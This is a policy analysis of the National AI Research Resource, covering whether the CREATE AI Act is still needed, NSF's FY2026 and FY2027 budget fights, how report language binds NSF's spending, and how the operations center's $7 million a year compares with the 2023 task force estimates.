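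**Donations and fees.** Companies have donated computing to the pilot without a NAIRR statute, and NSF can already accept gifts of money under its founding law. Its authority to charge fees and keep them is less clear. Federal agencies generally have to send the money they collect to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it, and NSF does not list charging users among the center's duties. The House bill as introduced and the Senate bill would let the program charge fees and keep the proceeds.

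If a statute required NSF to run the NAIRR, ending it would take another act of Congress, although Congress could still decline to fund it. Without such a statute, a future NSF director could shrink or end the NAIRR, as the agency has recently done with other work it supported. The operations center's continued funding depends on its performance, available money and "NAIRR priorities," which NSF can revise. Government Executive reported that NSF began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, and that the canceled projects included research on detecting deepfakes.

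One argument that the bill is now less necessary is that the NAIRR has survived the loss of Biden's order, a change of party in the White House and its own planned end date, and now has an operator with a five-year agreement. NSF's version is also broader than the Senate bill in one respect, because its goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security, and trust." No sponsor or senior official appears to have publicly argued that the bill is unnecessary for these reasons. FedScoop came closest, observing that NSF was expanding the NAIRR without further help from Congress.

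The case for still passing a law has more identifiable supporters. Biden administration science officials argued that a law would be important because a full NAIRR would need significant funding, according to FedScoop. In its January 2026 memo, the House Science Committee still treated the bill as the way to establish the NAIRR formally, four months after NSF began looking for an operator. Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Booker introduced the Senate bill three months after the memo. A sudden change of policy would also do more damage as more researchers come to depend on the NAIRR.

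The argument for a law is stronger, but it supports the Senate bill much better than the House committee's text. The Senate bill would give researchers a resource that NSF could not simply abandon. The House text would leave NSF almost as free as it is today until the director declared the pilot a success.

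## The fights over NSF's budget and the money for the NAIRR

NSF pays for the NAIRR Operations Center out of its regular appropriations, and President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut those appropriations by more than half. Congress refused the cut for fiscal year 2026 and had not settled NSF's funding for fiscal year 2027 by early December 2026.

| NSF's total budget | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
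|---|---|---|
| Level the year before | $9.06 billion | $8.75 billion |
| President's request | $3.9 billion | $3.96 billion |
| House committee bill | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Senate committee bill | $9.0 billion | Draft with a modest increase |
| Final law | $8.75 billion | None yet; stopgap through December 11, 2026 |

### The 2026 budget

The fiscal year 2026 budget request would have cut NSF's funding by 57 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). It would have cut the main research account by 58 percent and science education by 75 percent. The House and Senate appropriations committees proposed bills that were $2 billion apart, and neither had become law when the fiscal year began. A 43-day government shutdown followed. It ended in November 2025 with a stopgap law that ran until January 30, 2026, and Congress enacted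 the full-year budget that month.

The final law kept the research account at its 2025 level of $7.18 billion. Most of the savings came from science education, which was cut by 20 percent, and NSF's operations account, which was cut by 21 percent. Part of the operations cut is an accounting change, because NSF moved some agency-wide costs into the research account. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), from an association that lobbies for social scientists, called the outcome "a significant win." That is fair given that the alternative was a $3.9 billion budget for NSF, though the agency still received $310 million less than the year before.

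The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, but Congress later appropriated only about half that amount. If the CREATE AI Act had included a dollar figure, Congress could have fallen short of it in the same way.

### The NAIRR's own $30 million

The House and Senate appropriations committees both set aside money for the pilot in the reports accompanying their 2026 bills. The House figure was $25 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* recommended $30 million, and the final agreement, published by the same committee, provides that amount for the NAIRR.

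The Senate report also told NSF to brief the committee within 90 days of the law's enactment. The briefing was to cover the pilot's progress, what it would take to build the full NAIRR that the task force outlined in 2023, and the budgets NSF expected to need. COSSA points out that the final agreement kept earlier committee instructions unless it changed them, so the briefing was due in April 2026.

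NSF was instructed to spend the $30 million, but it is unclear how much of it the agency had spent when the fiscal year ended on September 30. The sum does not cover the NAIRR's full cost to NSF, because NAIRR researchers also use computers that NSF funds through other programs.

### How report language binds NSF

An appropriations act usually gives NSF one sum for each of its six accounts. The NAIRR's $30 million is part of the $7.18 billion research account and appears only in the explanatory statement, the final version of the committees' report language. Section 4 of the act, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as if it came from a conference committee, the joint panel that reconciles House and Senate bills.

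A conference committee's statement is not a statute either, and in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court held that instructions in committee reports do not legally bind an agency spending a lump sum. Agencies mostly follow them anyway, because the same committees write next year's budget.

Section 505 of the act does have the force of law. It requires an agency to notify both appropriations committees 15 days before it eliminates a program or cuts its funding by 10 percent. If the NAIRR counts as a program, as its heading in the statement suggests, NSF would have to give notice before taking $3 million from it. The threshold for increases is lower, so adding more than $500,000 would also require notice. But the section requires only notice, so NSF's director could still halve the NAIRR's funding 15 days after notifying the committees, though that would anger the people who fund the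 agency.

The statement also directs NSF not to cut any research directorate more than 5 percent below its 2024 level. This protects the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which manages the NAIRR and has traditionally been part of the computing directorate. That directorate had $989 million in 2024, so NSF must keep it at or above about $940 million. The president had requested $346 million for the directorate.

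The administration has already tested Congress's control of NSF's money. In March 2025 Trump canceled the agency's entire $234 million construction budget for that year, saying Congress had improperly labeled it emergency spending. The construction account pays for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, the Texas-led project that could supply much of the NAIRR's computing. Congress put $251 million into the account for 2026.

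A newer dispute is over who decides on grants. The White House budget office proposed changes that would have given political appointees control of science funding, according to Kovac in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. Congress paused the changes in the stopgap law of September 2026, and the pause depends on that law, as AIP noted in *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026). The Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group opposed to the cuts, warns in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that without stronger safeguards the administration could keep delaying and redirecting research money. Neither dispute was about the NAIRR in particular, but both matter to it because a small sum specified in report language is easier to move than one written into the act.

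### The case for the cuts, and what they would do to AI

NSF has described both requests as a "strategic alignment of resources in a constrained fiscal environment." It argues that, with less to spend, it should concentrate on technologies that promise economic growth and a lead over other countries, and share costs with industry. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives AI and quantum information science the highest priority.

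NSF's budget request includes $655 million for AI, the same amount as the year before and 3 percent more than NSF had planned to spend in 2024. At a hearing in July 2026, OSTP director Kratsios pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research. He also confirmed that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

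The claim to protect AI is accurate for its share of NSF's budget, which would rise from 7 percent in 2024 to about 17 percent under either request. But AI funding would increase only 3 percent over 2024 and then stay flat for another year, which is probably a cut after inflation. The 2026 request would also cut the computing directorate by 65 percent. AI funding can rise despite that cut because the AI total counts projects across the whole agency, from biology to education, and the directorate also supports computer science that NSF does not label as AI and shared machines that every field uses.

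The NAIRR needs those machines, and it needs users who have money for their research. Dana Ruiz, the hypothetical lecturer in Nebraska, might get free computing through the NAIRR but have no grant to pay the students who would help with the study. The AI spending described in the 2027 request includes cyberinfrastructure, data and testbeds, all of which the NAIRR offers, but the request does not commit any of that money to the NAIRR.

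### Why Congress refused

Republicans and Democrats in Congress both cited competition from other countries in rejecting the 2026 request, though in very different tones. In remarks quoted by the consultancy Federal Budget IQ, Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, presented the final bill as a way to counter China's growing investment in basic research. A summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee, evidently written for its Democrats, called the president's proposal "ludicrous" and warned that the cut would return NSF's funding to its level in 2000 while competitors increased theirs.

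The administration also cites foreign competition but disagrees with the Senate committee over how to win it. The White House would choose a few technologies and protect them from cuts. The committee argued, in effect, in its 2026 report that NSF's disciplines are "all part of a balanced whole," and it recommended level funding for research across them. The example of AI partly supports the committee's argument, because AI draws on mathematics, statistics, neuroscience and engineering. The 2026 request would have cut NSF's mathematics and physical sciences by two-thirds and its engineering by three-quarters.

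House Republicans stand somewhere between the two. Their committee has told NSF to prioritize AI and quantum computing, much as the White House wants, and has twice proposed a budget of $7.0 billion. *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, reports that Democrats warned against the cut at the subcommittee's session on the 2027 bill, while Republicans said little about it. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, argues that its standing in the executive branch has collapsed while the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it." Both committees did reject the president's figure, but the House committee's proposals would still cut NSF's budget by a fifth or more.

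### The 2027 budget and the December deadline

NSF's 2027 request totals $4.86 billion, including a separate $900 million to build an Antarctic icebreaker. Excluding the icebreaker, the request is $3.96 billion, 55 percent less than in 2026.

The House Appropriations Committee's figure for its bill needs a similar correction. The bill would cut NSF's combined funding for research and education by 21 percent, from $8.11 billion in 2026 to $6.44 billion. The committee reports a cut of only 10 percent to the research account, but COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) explains that the bill also moves science education into that account. The bill does not specify how NSF should divide the money between the two.

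The Senate committee published its draft on November 12, six months after the House committee finished. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the draft would give NSF a modest increase. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NSF as one of several strategic fields, alongside quantum science and weather and climate research.

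NSF is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies open at existing funding levels. The House cleared it on September 1 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and it expires on December 11. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee and a cosponsor of the Senate's CREATE AI Act, said in November that nobody was talking about finishing the full-year bills. He expected another stopgap until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration has reportedly suggested March 31 as its end date, while some Democrats want an earlier one.

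A stopgap is better for the NAIRR than the House bill would be, because it keeps NSF's budget close to $8.75 billion a year. If NSF keeps funding the NAIRR at the 2026 rate, the program will get about $6 million for the 72 days to December 11. But planning is harder under a stopgap, because the Operations Center's two-year plan is due around now and nobody yet knows how much NSF will have to spend in the plan's first year.

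### How $7 million a year compares with the original plan

The Operations Center's $35 million over five years averages $7 million a year. The task force that designed the NAIRR estimated in its 2023 report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, that the operating organization alone would cost $55 million to $65 million a year, roughly eight to nine times as much.

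The comparison is reasonable because both sums pay for staff, a portal, user support and coordination among suppliers. It is not exact, because the task force envisioned a much larger NAIRR and gave the operator some duties that remain with NSF, such as choosing which resources to fund. Those differences don't easily explain such a wide gap, so the center will probably have to serve fewer people, or serve them less well, than the task force intended.

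The task force's better-known estimate is $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, which seems to be the source of the $430 million a year in the House committee's 2024 bill. The center's $7 million is less than 2 percent of that annual amount, but the comparison is misleading because about $2.25 billion of the estimate was for computing, data and other resources, and the center may not spend its award on research computing. A fair comparison would also count the NAIRR's donated cloud credits, the machines NSF already funds and other agencies' contributions, but no single budget line includes all of these.

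The same estimates indicate roughly how much it would strain NSF to have to run the NAIRR without added funding. The strain would depend on the size of the NAIRR and of NSF's budget.

| What NSF would have to cover | Cost per year | Share of $8.75 billion | Share of $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations Center award | $7 million | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| NAIRR funding Congress directed for 2026 | $30 million | 0.3% | 0.75% |
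| Task force's operating organization (midpoint) | $60 million | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Task force's full NAIRR | $433 million | 5% | 11% |

These shares understate the strain, because NSF would be unlikely to spread the cost over the whole agency. If the computing directorate paid, the $60 million operating organization would take 6 percent of the directorate's budget at the 2026 floor of $940 million, or 17 percent at the $346 million the president requested. The full NAIRR would cost nearly half of the $940 million and more than the entire $346 million.

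Even with a $4 billion budget, NSF could afford the small office, operator and portal that would meet its duty under the House bill as introduced or the Senate bill. The computing that Ruiz could apply for would depend far more on what companies and other agencies chose to give.
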